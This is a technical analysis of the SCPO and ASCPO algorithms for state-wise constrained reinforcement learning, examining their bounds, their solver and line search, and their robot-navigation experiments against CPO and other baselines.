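With a threshold of zero, Proposition 1 guarantees only that a perfectly safe policy stays perfectly safe. It does not guarantee that a policy with occasional violations will become safe, which is the purpose of training. In the one run for which Zhao and colleagues compare the bound with the true cost, the expected maximum cost was between 0.01 and 0.05, so the exact update had no solution. The algorithm still ran because it solves an approximate version of the problem and has a recovery step for cases without a solution.

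A positive threshold avoids the impasse because a policy that meets the limit can always stay unchanged, but it may not be able to change much. With $w=0.1$ and a current expected maximum of 0.05, a new policy with the same predicted cost needs an $\epsilon_D$ of at most 0.00025. A policy exactly at the limit can change only if doing so reduces the expected cost, averaged over the steps of an episode, by at least a fifth of $\epsilon_D$. Few changes will meet this condition, because most steps of a typical episode carry little risk of raising the maximum.

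### The measured gap

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude from an experiment that their theoretical bound is tight in practice. In a task where a simple point robot must reach a goal among eight circular hazards, they tracked the expected maximum cost during training and compared it with the surrogate value computed from the previous policy. Apart from a short initial period, the surrogate stayed about 0.001 above the true value.

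A gap of 0.001 is hard to reconcile with a penalty of $200\epsilon_D$, because $\epsilon_D$ would have to be at most 0.000005. One action by the new policy could then change the expected maximum cost by no more than five millionths in any state, even at the edge of a hazard. With the corrected factor, the limit would be 0.00000016. Many episodes are shorter than 1,000 steps because the environment resets when the robot reaches the goal, but even with a horizon of 100 steps the limit would be only 0.00005. Values this small are possible if the policy hardly changes, but they are implausible for a maximum over all states while the policy is still learning.

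Zhao and colleagues do not say how they computed $\epsilon_D$ or the penalty for this comparison. Their pseudocode treats the penalty as a fixed number during each update, although it depends on the new policy. A maximum over sampled states would miss the most dangerous states and be too low. If the penalty was close to zero or missing, the plot compares the true cost with the prediction alone, which should be accurate for small policy changes.

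The two curves overlap at the start of the run, which fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues attribute the overlap to approximation errors. If $\epsilon_D$ had been as large as 0.001, the penalty would have been 0.2, four times the highest cost in the run, and only errors of that size could have made the curves meet. The comparison is good evidence that the prediction works well for small updates in one task, with a robot that has two controls, but it is not evidence that the penalty in Theorem 1 is small.

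## The SCPO algorithm step by step

No computer can carry out SCPO's theoretical update exactly, because the update involves averages over all augmented states and a search over every policy the network can represent. In practice, SCPO borrows CPO's solver, which replaces the update with a simpler problem that has an explicit solution, and then checks the result against the data. In outline, one run of the algorithm looks like this:

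```
repeat for each epoch k:
    run the current policy for 30,000 steps
    at each step:  D = max(cost - M, 0);  M = M + D
    fit V to the future rewards
    discard zero targets at random until they are no more
        numerous than the others; fit V_D to what remains
    estimate the advantages of rewards and increments
    compute g, b, K and z (defined below)
    if the small problem has a solution:  x = that solution
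    else:                                 x = recovery step
    for j = 0, 1, 2, ...:
        try the parameters  theta_k + 0.8^j * x
        accept them and stop if
            the average KL divergence is at most delta, and
            the predicted cost rises by at most max(-z, 0), and
            the predicted reward does not fall
                (not required for a recovery step)
```

### From episodes to advantages

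The running maximum $M$ and the increments $D$ follow directly from the recorded costs, so this part of the theory needs no approximation.

One network then learns the value function $V$ for the discounted reward, and another learns $V_D$ for the undiscounted increments. Zhao and colleagues estimate the two advantages at step $t$ as

$$r_t+\gamma V(\hat s_{t+1})-V(\hat s_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_t+V_D(\hat s_{t+1})-V_D(\hat s_t).$$

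They write that one can compute $V$ as the discounted future return, but this return can only serve as the network's training target. If it replaced $V$ in the formula, every estimated advantage would be zero, because the return from one step always equals the reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next. The estimate is informative only because the network averages over similar situations in different episodes.

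Their settings also include an "advantage discount factor", which suggests that they used generalized advantage estimation. This method adds the same differences from later steps, with weights that shrink at each step. Achiam and colleagues used it for CPO and found that the cost advantages needed a factor below 1 for the more complex robots. Without it, CPO greatly overestimated how strongly the cost depended on the policy's parameters and took unsafe steps. They used 0.5 for costs in those tasks and 0.95 for rewards. The SCPO paper gives no separate factor for the increments.

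### Learning from targets that are mostly zero

The training target for $V_D$ at step $t$ is the sum of the remaining increments, $c_{\max}-M_t$. During an episode, it falls each time the cost reaches a new maximum and stays at zero after the highest cost has occurred. If a robot touches a pillar at steps 100 and 900 of a 1,000-step episode, the target is 1 through step 100 and 0 afterward. The corresponding target for CPO, the discounted future cost, reaches zero only after step 900. A network that always predicts zero therefore has a small average error on SCPO's targets, even though it never predicts an upcoming increase in the maximum cost.

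Zhao and colleagues therefore sub-sample the targets, discarding zero targets until there are as many zero as non-zero ones. They report that this improved training in a drone task. They also tried over-sampling the non-zero targets, but the results were not promising. In their code for ASCPO, SCPO's successor, sub-sampling is an option that users turn on through the experiment's name.

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* treats the imbalance between zero and nonzero cost targets as specific to SCPO, but it affects other methods too once violations become rare. In the paper's single-pillar task, CPO ended with an average of 0.23 contact steps per episode. At least three quarters of its episodes therefore had no contact, so all their cost targets were zero.

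Sub-sampling also has a side effect that they do not discuss. Discarding zeros is harmless where the network's input already determines the target, but it distorts the values where the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that 300 of 30,000 targets equal 1 and the rest equal 0, so that only one zero in 99 survives. In a state from which a first contact follows 10% of the time, the correct value is 0.1. After sub-sampling, the average target in that state is

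$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9/99}\approx0.92.$$

In the same way, the network predicts 0.99 where the correct value is 0.5. If an action from such a state causes a contact, its one-step advantage is only 0.01 instead of 0.5, because the predicted value was already close to 1. Giving each remaining zero a weight of 99 would remove the bias, but the paper mentions no such correction. The estimate of the current expected maximum cost, $J_D(\pi_k)$, is unaffected if it is computed directly from the recorded episodes.

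### The small optimization problem

To predict how a new policy would perform, SCPO reweights actions that the old policy has already taken. If the new policy chooses an action with probability 0.6 and the old one chose it with probability 0.5, each recorded instance counts 1.2 times. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, the predicted change in the expected maximum cost is

$$L_D(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{\text{all steps}}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|\hat s_t)}{\pi_k(a_t|\hat s_t)}\,\hat A_D(\hat s_t,a_t),$$

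where $n$ is the number of episodes and $\hat A_D$ is the estimated increment advantage. The reward prediction has the same form. The reweighting changes only the choice of actions, not the states.

SCPO then approximates both predictions by linear functions of the change in parameters, $x=\theta-\theta_k$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the predicted reward and $b$ that of the predicted cost. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy, so its leading term is quadratic, $\frac12x^\top Kx$, where $K$ is its matrix of second derivatives. The problem becomes

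$$\max_x\ g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad z+b^\top x\le0,\qquad\tfrac12x^\top Kx\le\delta,$$

$$z=J_D(\pi_k)+2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\tfrac12\delta}-w.$$

The number $z$ is the current policy's expected maximum cost plus the penalty, minus the limit $w$. A policy can therefore meet the limit and still have a positive $z$. For example, if $w=0.1$, the expected maximum cost is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.2, then $z$ is 0.15. CPO has no penalty in its constraint, so its $z$ would be −0.05.

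A network may have thousands of parameters, but the dual problem has only one unknown for each constraint of the small problem. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier for the KL limit and $\nu$ the one for the cost limit. For given multipliers, the best step is

$$x=\frac1\lambda K^{-1}(g-\nu b).$$

Substituting this step back leaves

$$\min_{\lambda>0,\ \nu\ge0}\ \frac{q-2\nu p+\nu^2u}{2\lambda}+\lambda\delta-\nu z,$$

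with $q=g^\top K^{-1}g$, $p=g^\top K^{-1}b$ and $u=b^\top K^{-1}b$. The dual printed by Achiam and colleagues has $\lambda\delta/2$ in place of $\lambda\delta$, which fits a limit of $\delta$ on $x^\top Kx$ rather than on half of it. A program that copied it literally would use only half of the permitted KL divergence.

With one cost, the solution has a closed form. The solver first tries TRPO's unconstrained step, $\sqrt{2\delta/q}\,K^{-1}g$, and keeps it if it satisfies the cost constraint. Otherwise both limits are active, and

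$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{q-p^2/u}{2\delta-z^2/u}},\qquad\nu=\frac{p+\lambda z}{u}.$$

For a network with 8,000 parameters, $K$ has 64 million entries, and inverting it would be too slow. The conjugate gradient method approximates $K^{-1}g$ and $K^{-1}b$ using only products of $K$ with vectors.

### Recovery when no step is feasible

The greatest reduction in predicted cost that the quadratic trust region allows is $\sqrt{2\delta u}$. If $z$ is larger than that, the problem has no solution, and SCPO follows CPO in ignoring the reward and taking the step that reduces the cost most:

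$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{u}}\,K^{-1}b.$$

An example with two parameters shows how the step depends on $z$. Both parameters raise the reward equally, but only the first raises the cost, so $g=(1,1)$ and $b=(1,0)$. If $K$ is the identity matrix and $\delta=0.02$, the step can be at most 0.2 long.

| $z$ | Step $x$ | Predicted change in cost | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | (0.14, 0.14) | +0.14 | +0.28 |
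| 0 | (0, 0.20) | 0 | +0.20 |
| 0.12 | (−0.12, 0.16) | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| 0.18 | (−0.18, 0.09) | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| 0.30 (recovery) | (−0.20, 0) | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The penalty increases $z$, which makes recovery more likely. In the SCPO experiments, where $w=0$, a penalty as large as the theory suggests would have triggered recovery at almost every update, and the robots would hardly have learned to reach their goals. They did learn, which is further evidence that the penalty was small or absent in practice.

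### The line search and its relaxed test

Because the linear and quadratic approximations are inexact, SCPO tests the proposed step on the sampled data before accepting it. If the step fails, SCPO multiplies it by 0.8 and tries again, up to 100 times. After 100 reductions the step is almost zero, so a failed search leaves the policy essentially unchanged.

The first test requires the average KL divergence, now computed without the quadratic approximation, to be at most $\delta$. The test for cost is

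$$L_D(\theta)-L_D(\theta_k)\le\max(-z,0).$$

The subtraction is necessary because estimated advantages rarely average to exactly zero under the current policy. If $z$ is negative, the test enforces the original constraint, so the predicted cost may rise by at most the remaining margin. If $z$ is positive, the original constraint would require the predicted cost to fall by at least $z$, but the relaxed test accepts any step that does not increase that cost.

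Without this relaxation, shortening a step would be useless whenever $z$ is positive. In the third row of the table, the full step reduces the predicted cost by exactly the required 0.12. Shortening the step once lowers the reduction to 0.096, which fails the original constraint but passes the relaxed test.

Zhao and colleagues describe the relaxation as a last resort, but their pseudocode applies the relaxed test from the first attempt. The documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, contains code for the CPO method of Achiam and colleagues with the same test, so in practice the relaxation does not distinguish SCPO from CPO. OmniSafe's trust region check is also looser, accepting up to 1.5 times the target KL divergence.

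All the SCPO experiments used a threshold of zero and non-negative costs, so $z$ could never be negative and the cost test required only that the predicted expected maximum cost not rise. The threshold and the penalty could affect the direction and length of the proposed step, but not whether SCPO accepted it.

The reward test can stop learning. The printed pseudocode waives it only when the small problem has no solution. In the fourth row of the table, a solution exists, but it lowers the reward to reduce the cost. Shorter versions of the step also lower the reward, so the search rejects them all and the policy remains unsafe. In the example, this happens for every $z$ between about 0.14 and 0.2. A larger violation would trigger recovery, which has no reward test. New samples may end the deadlock by chance, but a simpler fix is to waive the reward test whenever $z$ is positive. The OmniSafe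 code skips the test in some of the five cases it distinguishes.

### What remains of the theoretical update

| Theoretical update | Algorithm |
|---|---|
| Running maximum and increments | Kept exactly |
| Expected maximum cost of the current policy | Estimated from the sampled episodes |
| Exact advantages | Estimated with neural networks |
| Surrogates for reward and cost | Linear when choosing the step, reweighted samples when testing it |
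| KL limit | Quadratic when choosing the step, computed on sampled states when testing it |
| $\epsilon_D$, which depends on the new policy | Treated as a fixed number during the update |
| Discounted weights on states in the reward surrogate | Apparently dropped |
| New policy must meet the limit | Dropped when $z>0$ |

The last row alone invalidates Proposition 1, the cost guarantee, for the algorithm in use, because an accepted policy may still exceed the limit. The SCPO paper nevertheless states in its conclusion that the approach has guarantees "at each iteration".

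The pseudocode is also ambiguous about the scale of $b$. $J_D$ is a total for a whole episode, so $b$ must measure the change in that total, but the pseudocode defines $b$ through an expectation over sampled states and actions. If a program computes this as an average over steps, $b$ is too small by a factor of the episode length, which can be 1,000. The program must then divide $z$ by the same factor, which the pseudocode does not mention. Otherwise even a small violation would seem impossible to correct within the trust region, and the algorithm would use the recovery step nearly every time.

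The KL limit raises the same issue. OmniSafe's CPO code limits the mean of the divergences rather than their sum.

### Settings and deployment

The policy and value networks each have two hidden layers of 64 units. The KL limit is $\delta=0.02$ and the reward discount is $\gamma=0.99$. Most robots trained for 200 epochs, or six million steps, which took about seven hours on a server with one graphics card. The four-legged "ant" and the two-legged "walker" trained for 1,000 epochs, which took about 60 hours. The SCPO paper gives conflicting values for two settings. Its text gives an advantage discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.01, while its table of settings gives 0.97 and, for the value networks, 0.001. Anyone reproducing the results would have to check these values in the code that Zhao and colleagues released.

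SCPO's developers warn that reaching zero violations takes careful tuning of the network, the learning rate and the cost limit. For safety-critical uses, they "strongly" recommend adding an explicit safety monitor, which checks or modifies the policy's actions before the robot carries them out, although they designed SCPO to work without one because learned monitors make mistakes. Their example of a monitor is control saturation, which caps the commands sent to the motors. They are too optimistic in expecting such a monitor to "completely eliminate" safety problems. Capping motor commands can keep a robot slow, but a slow robot can still drive into a pillar. Ruling that out would require knowledge of how the robot responds to commands, which SCPO was meant to avoid needing.

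## What the SCPO experiments show

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO on simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards or pillars. SCPO had the lowest cost per episode in 12 of the 14 tasks in their tables, and in the median task its cost was about a third of CPO's. When the same group ran SCPO again for the ASCPO paper in 2024, most of its advantage over CPO disappeared. No other group appears to have tested it.

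### Robots, obstacles and rival methods

The tasks extend Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated navigation problems, with new robots and obstacles. The simplest robot is a point mass with two controls. The others are a three-link swimmer, a drone, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant, a three-jointed arm and a humanoid with 17 controls. Each task is named for its robot, obstacle type and number of obstacles, so in Ant-Hazard-8 the ant must cross an area with eight circular hazards.

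At each step, the robot's reward is the distance it has moved closer to the goal, plus 1 when it arrives. The episode ends at the goal or after 1,000 steps. As described earlier, the cost is the depth inside a hazard, or 1 per step of contact with a pillar.

Zhao and colleagues compared SCPO with eight other methods. TRPO ignores costs and shows how dangerous a task is without any safety mechanism. Five methods build the constraint into the training of the policy:

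- CPO
- TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses an adaptive penalty
- PCPO, which takes TRPO's step and then projects the result back onto the policies that satisfy the constraint
- TRPO-IPO, which adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective
- TRPO-FAC, a Lagrangian method whose multiplier depends on the state

The last two, TRPO-SL (safety layer) and TRPO-USL (unrolling safety layer), learn to predict costs and correct unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. All nine methods used policy networks of the same size and TRPO-style updates, and every constrained method had a cost limit of zero.

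### What the three metrics measure

The tables list three numbers per method, averaged over two training runs with different random seeds. The return is the total reward of an episode, and the episode cost is the sum of its state-wise costs, both measured in the last epoch. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

SCPO constrains the expected maximum cost, which is not one of these measures. Zhao and colleagues plot that quantity only for SCPO, so their results do not show whether SCPO beats the other methods at its own objective. SCPO's lead in the tables is more surprising because they rank the methods by total cost, which CPO and the Lagrangian methods are designed to reduce.

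The return barely depends on how long the robot takes. When the reductions in distance are added up, everything cancels except the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. A robot that makes a long detour around the hazards therefore earns the same undiscounted return as one that drives straight through them. Nearly all the returns lie between 2.4 and 2.7, whatever the method. The claim that SCPO reduces cost "without sacrificing reward" thus means little more than that its robots still reach the goal. (Speed does matter during training, where the reward is discounted.)

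The cost rate measures how safe the learning process was. With one pillar, SCPO's rate was 0.0003, or about 1,800 steps of contact over six million training steps, compared with about 15,600 for TRPO. Even in this easy task, the robot learned to avoid the pillar through repeated contact with it.

### Results

The table gives the episode cost for eight of the tasks. The last column shows the best of the remaining six methods.

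| Task | SCPO | CPO | TRPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Hazard-8 | 0.143 | 0.294 | 0.541 | 0.384 (PCPO) |
| Point-Pillar-1 | 0.004 | 0.234 | 0.290 | 0.070 (TRPO-FAC) |
| Point-Pillar-8 | 0.259 | 0.566 | 3.481 | 0.426 (TRPO-FAC) |
| Swimmer-Hazard-4 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.205 | 0.200 (TRPO-FAC) |
| Drone-3DHazard-1 | 0.042 | 0.071 | 0.309 | 0.004 (TRPO-SL) |
| Drone-3DHazard-8 | 0.048 | 0.694 | 0.456 | 0.107 (TRPO-FAC) |
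| Ant-Hazard-8 | 0.033 | 0.133 | 0.187 | 0.096 (TRPO-FAC) |
| Walker-Hazard-8 | 0.055 | 0.178 | 0.327 | 0.128 (TRPO-FAC) |

In all 14 tasks, SCPO had a lower episode cost than CPO and the lowest cost rate of the nine methods. Returns were similar. On Point-Hazard-8, for example, SCPO and TRPO both had a return of 2.58, and CPO had a return of 2.64.

Zhao and colleagues describe the results as approximately zero violations in all environments, though SCPO's cost was above zero in every task. The description fits Point-Pillar-1, where the average cost was 0.004. Any episode with contact has a cost of at least 1, so at least 99.6% of episodes had none. With eight pillars, the same reasoning shows only that at least 74% of episodes had no contact.

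The two tasks that SCPO did not win both involve the drone. With one floating hazard, the safety layer's cost was a tenth of SCPO's, and with four it was slightly lower (0.053 against 0.055). But the safety layer failed badly on other robots. On the ant, its cost was 4.13, which was 22 times TRPO's. Zhao and colleagues attribute such failures to the safety layer's linear cost model, which is inaccurate for robots with complicated dynamics.

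On Point-Pillar-8, SCPO had the lowest return of all nine methods, at 2.42, while the others ranged from 2.56 to 2.64. Since a detour does not lower the return, the robot probably failed to reach the goal in some episodes.

The SCPO paper gives only learning curves for the arm and the humanoid. On the humanoid, SCPO had the lowest cost rate but a higher episode cost than several other methods. Zhao and colleagues explain that SCPO took more cautious routes, so its episodes lasted longer and accumulated more cost. That may be so, but it is also a reason to distrust the cost rate, because extra time spent in a safe place lowers a robot's cost per step without making the trip any safer.

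### How strong were the rivals?

TRPO-IPO was hardly a useful baseline. In 8 of the 14 tasks, its return, episode cost and cost rate match TRPO's to every printed digit, so the barrier apparently had no effect. This is because the barrier is the logarithm of the margin between the cost and its limit, and that margin is never positive when the limit is zero and costs are non-negative.

The Lagrangian baseline looks weak too. On Point-Hazard-8 it reduced TRPO's cost by only 5%. Results from *GUARD*, the same group's benchmark, suggest that the settings were at fault. *GUARD* covers the methods described above except SCPO, again with a limit of zero and two seeds. In its version of the goal task, a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches one, and the episode continues. (The SCPO paper's appendix describes the task in the same way, but its main text says that the environment resets at the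 goal, and returns of about 2.6 leave room for only one goal per episode.) The two papers give very different pictures of how much each method reduces cost:

| Episode cost as a share of TRPO's | SCPO paper | *GUARD* |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian, point robot, eight hazards | 95% | 34% |
| CPO, point robot, eight hazards | 54% | 43% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, ant, eight hazards | 89% | 35% |
| CPO, ant, eight hazards | 71% | 102% |

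Both papers used a Lagrangian learning rate of 0.005, but a point-robot episode under TRPO incurred a cost of 7.5 in *GUARD* and only 0.54 in the SCPO experiments. The multiplier grows in proportion to the excess cost, so it rose roughly 14 times more slowly in the SCPO experiments, at least at first. Zhao and colleagues write that they tuned each method's own settings by hand "to attain reasonable performance", but they apparently did not adapt the Lagrangian learning rate to the shorter episodes.

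The experiments include a test of larger Lagrangian penalties on Point-Hazard-8. Increasing the penalty cut both the episode cost and the cost rate considerably, but the robot learned to reach the goal much more slowly. SCPO still learned faster and ended with a lower episode cost, while its cost rate was "not inferior". This is better evidence for SCPO than the main comparison, but it covers only one task and the simplest robot.

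In the SCPO experiments, TRPO-USL's cost of 0.592 on Point-Hazard-8 was higher than TRPO's. But in the paper that introduced TRPO-USL, *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that it outperformed four other safe methods across six tasks. Their conditions were different, with another underlying learning algorithm, a cost of 0 or 1 per step, and a limit of 0.1 on the discounted future cost from each state. They avoided a near-zero limit on the cost of a whole episode because they thought an agent under such a limit often either stops improving or exceeds it. A violation is likely over thousands of steps, and it is hard to trace to the actions that caused it.

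The cost rate also puts both action-correcting methods at a disadvantage, because they ran plain TRPO for the first third of training to collect data for their cost predictions. On Drone-3DHazard-1, the safety layer's cost rate was 0.0004, compared with 0.0014 for TRPO. That is about what it would be if the robot incurred cost only during this warm-up.

### Where the advantage could come from

Zhao and colleagues argue that the other methods trained end to end fail because they minimize the discounted total cost, while SCPO restricts the maximum cost. But when the limit is zero, both constraints allow the same policies, so SCPO's lower costs must come from searching for those policies more effectively.

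SCPO may have had lower costs than CPO because the increments are easier to estimate. A robot that gets stuck against a pillar for 200 steps adds 200 to the episode's total cost but only 1 to the sum of increments, so a few bad episodes cannot dominate the data. SCPO's lead was in fact largest with one and four pillars, where its cost was lower by factors of about 60 and 90. Other possible explanations are the missing discount and the sub-sampling of zero targets, which makes the predicted risk too high and might make the policy more cautious.

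The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. In the only sub-sampling ablation, on Drone-3DHazard-8, SCPO earned more reward and came closer to zero cost with sub-sampling than without it. Zhao and colleagues did not try sub-sampling on the other methods because they regarded the imbalance as specific to SCPO. Running CPO with sub-sampling, or running a Lagrangian method on the increments, would show how much each component contributes.

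The improvement requires little extra computation. On a task with eight hazards, SCPO used nearly the same time and GPU memory as CPO and slightly more CPU resources. This is unsurprising, since the two share a solver.

Zhao and colleagues did not test the case in which the two kinds of constraint differ. With a positive threshold, a designer could allow the robot to enter the edge of a hazard, to a depth of 0.05 for example, but never to go deeper. SCPO is meant for such limits, which a CMDP budget cannot express directly.

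The short episodes also hide a weakness of SCPO, which is that it doesn't count repeated violations. Dividing TRPO's episode cost on Point-Hazard-8 by its cost rate gives an episode length of roughly 75 steps, which leaves the robot little time to repeat a violation. *GUARD*'s episodes last 1,000 steps and include around ten goals for the point robot, so there is much more time for repeated violations.

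*GUARD* would be a more demanding test for another reason. Slow robots reach fewer goals, so its returns show how much performance is lost to safety. With the ant, TRPO-Lagrangian cut the episode cost from 8.0 to 2.8, but its return fell from 59 to 35. *GUARD* also includes tasks in which the robot pushes a ball, chases moving targets or keeps intruders out of a protected area. Some of its hazards, called "ghosts", move toward the robot. In the intruder task, the drone with a safety layer had a cost of exactly zero, but its return was −372, compared with −242 for TRPO. The *GUARD* paper cites SCPO but does not test it.

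### Two seeds and a second attempt

Two training runs per task are too few to settle any single comparison, and the tables give no measure of spread. The difference between 0.053 and 0.055 on Drone-3DHazard-4, for example, is not meaningful. But SCPO's lead over CPO in all 14 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. If each task were a coin flip, SCPO would lead in all 14 about once in 16,000 attempts. The lead could still come from something that affects every task in the same direction, such as the group tuning its own method more carefully.

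The ASCPO paper offers a partial check, because Zhao and colleagues ran SCPO again there as one of the baselines. The results were much worse:

| Task | SCPO, 2023 | SCPO, 2024 | CPO, 2024 | TRPO, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Pillar-1 | 0.004 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.118 |
| Point-Pillar-4 | 0.006 | 0.251 | 0.296 | 0.413 |
| Point-Pillar-8 | 0.259 | 3.256 | 0.845 | 2.358 |
| Swimmer-Hazard-8 | 0.153 | 1.009 | 0.811 | 0.775 |
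| Ant-Hazard-8 | 0.033 | 0.298 | 0.328 | 0.404 |
| Walker-Hazard-8 | 0.055 | 0.276 | 0.322 | 0.422 |

In two of these tasks, SCPO was less safe than TRPO, which ignores costs. SCPO still had a lower cost than CPO in eight of the eleven pillar, swimmer, drone, ant and walker tasks. But in the median task, its cost was about nine tenths of CPO's in the second paper, compared with a quarter in the first.

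TRPO's costs also changed, by a factor of about six in two tasks. The tasks or settings may have differed, which would mean that SCPO's advantage depends on them. Otherwise, results vary so much from run to run that the two seeds behind the 2023 figures were far too few.

SCPO failed in the opposite way on a new task in the 2024 paper. With one ghost, the point robot's cost was zero to four decimal places, but its return was only 1.46, compared with about 2.4 for the other methods. It apparently stayed safe by often not reaching the goal.

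The 2024 paper does not settle the question about the humanoid, because at least one of its humanoid and arm tables must contain a copying error. Nine of the twelve rows are identical in the two tables, and the other three each differ in one number. For example, SCPO's humanoid cost of 0.3354 is exactly half its arm cost of 0.6708, while its return and cost rate are the same in both.

### Later evaluations

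Researchers still test new safe methods on similar tasks, mostly in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, but they have left SCPO out of their comparisons. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses CPO, Sauté RL and four other methods as baselines. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes CPO, PCPO, IPO and several first-order and Lagrangian methods. The omission is most surprising in *SB-TRPO* (2025), because its method is a trust-region method for hard constraints and so is closely related to SCPO. Its ten baselines include CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) compares its method with seven other constrained methods.

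Convenience is a likely reason these papers left SCPO out of their comparisons. The 2025 paper on safer actions adapted all its baselines from the OmniSafe library, *CSPO* also ran its experiments in OmniSafe, and *SB-TRPO* relied mainly on SafePO, another shared library. SCPO's developers released its code separately, so including it takes more work.

Some of these papers also report metrics that suit state-wise safety better than the cost rate does. *SB-TRPO* gives a safety probability for each method and flags those below 50%. The 2026 paper on cone constraints reports the share of episodes that violate the constraint, over five seeds instead of two. When costs are 0 or 1, this share is the expected maximum cost, which SCPO is designed to limit. The paper's own method violated the constraint in less than 0.5% of episodes on two of its four tasks, with returns close to the best baseline's.

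## From the expected maximum to a probability bound

SCPO limits the expected maximum cost, which can stay low even if a few episodes go badly wrong. For the car that incurs a cost of 1 for drifting and 20 for a crash, a limit of 1 still allows a crash on one trip in twenty. Absolute state-wise constrained policy optimization (ASCPO), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, also limits the variance of the maximum cost, which a rare crash raises sharply. The new constraint makes severe violations much rarer. However, the probability that ASCPO's theorem guarantees can be close to zero, the proof contains errors, and the implementation replaces several of the theorem's quantities with tuned settings.

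### Mean plus a multiple of the variance

Let $\sigma^2(\pi)$ be the variance of the maximum cost over the episodes of a policy $\pi$, and $J_D(\pi)$ its mean, as before. ASCPO requires

$$J_D(\pi)+k\,\sigma^2(\pi)\le w,$$

where the designer chooses the factor $k\ge0$. For $k=0$ this is SCPO's constraint.

Suppose the car never drifts and crashes on a fraction $q$ of its trips. The mean is $20q$ and the variance is $400q(1-q)$. With $w=1$ and $k=7$, the value used in the ASCPO experiments, the constraint becomes $20q+2{,}800q(1-q)\le1$. This allows a crash on about one trip in 2,800, whereas bounding the mean alone would allow one in twenty.

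The idea comes from an algorithm for rewards called absolute policy optimization (APO), which Zhao, Li and colleagues introduced in *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023). APO maximizes the mean return minus $k$ times its variance, so that bad episodes improve along with average ones. On 62 Atari video games, APO had the highest final average reward in 29, compared with 17 for proximal policy optimization (PPO) and 12 for TRPO. It had the highest reward on the worst episodes in 27 games, so its advantage there was no larger than on average. When Zhao and colleagues varied $k$ in one game, a moderate value worked best, because a small $k$ gave too little control over bad episodes and a large one made the agent too conservative.

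### From a variance to a probability

Cantelli's inequality turns a mean and a variance into a probability. Take any $t>0$ and $u\ge0$. If the maximum cost exceeds its mean by at least $t$, then $(c_{\max}-J_D+u)^2$ is at least $(t+u)^2$. The average of this square is $\sigma^2+u^2$, so by Markov's inequality

$$P(c_{\max}-J_D\ge t)\le\frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(t+u)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest for $u=\sigma^2/t$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Setting $t=k\sigma^2$ gives

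$$P(c_{\max}>J_D+k\sigma^2)\le\frac{1}{k^2\sigma^2+1}.$$

ASCPO's constraint keeps $J_D+k\sigma^2$ within $w$, so the probability of exceeding $w$ is no larger than this. The bound still depends on the policy's own variance. To obtain one figure for all policies, Zhao and colleagues replace $\sigma^2$ with $\psi$, the smallest variance that any policy attains, and state the confidence as

$$p=1-\frac{1}{k^2\psi+1}.$$

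The paper concludes that a large enough $k$ brings $p$ as close to 1 as the designer likes. This requires $\psi$ to be positive, which the paper assumes without proof.

### How much confidence the formula gives

The assumption fails whenever some policy has the same maximum cost in every episode. For example, a car that drifts on every trip but never crashes has a maximum of 1 each time, and a robot that never touches a pillar has a maximum of 0. If either policy is possible, $\psi=0$ and the formula gives a confidence of 0% for every $k$. When costs are non-negative and the threshold is zero, as in all of the ASCPO experiments, the only policies that meet the constraint are those whose maximum cost has a mean and a variance of zero. These policies never violate the limit, but the formula still gives a confidence of 0% for them.

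Using the policy's own variance in place of $\psi$ avoids this extreme but not the underlying weakness:

| Standard deviation of the maximum cost | Confidence for $k=7$ | Confidence for $k=10$ | $k$ needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 4% | 218 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 50% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 96% | 8.7 |

The more consistent the policy, the weaker the probability bound. The constraint leaves a margin of $k\sigma^2$ between the mean and the threshold, and as the standard deviation $\sigma$ decreases, this margin shrinks faster than $\sigma$ does. With $\sigma=0.02$ and $k=10$, the margin is 0.004, a fifth of one standard deviation. In a task where contact costs 1 and anything else 0, the standard deviation of the maximum cannot exceed 0.5, so $k=7$ cannot guarantee more than a 92% probability of staying within the threshold.

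Adding a mean to a variance also makes the constraint depend on the unit of cost. If the car's designer divides every cost and the threshold by ten, drifting costs 0.1, a crash costs 2 and the threshold is 0.1. The task is the same, but the mean falls by a factor of ten and the variance by a factor of 100. With $k=7$, the constraint now allows a crash on one trip in 300 instead of one in 2,800.

A limit on the mean plus $k$ standard deviations would solve both problems. Cantelli's inequality then gives a confidence of $1-1/(k^2+1)$ for any unit and any variance, and $k=4.4$ is enough for 95%. Zhao and colleagues do not explain why they chose the variance. It is probably easier to bound because, unlike a standard deviation, it splits into contributions from single steps.

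Both versions penalize variation even when it is harmless. With $w=1$ and $k=7$, a car that drifts on every trip satisfies ASCPO's constraint, since the mean is 1 and the variance 0. A car that drifts on only half of its trips violates the constraint, because $0.5+7\times0.25=2.25$, even though it never exceeds the threshold.

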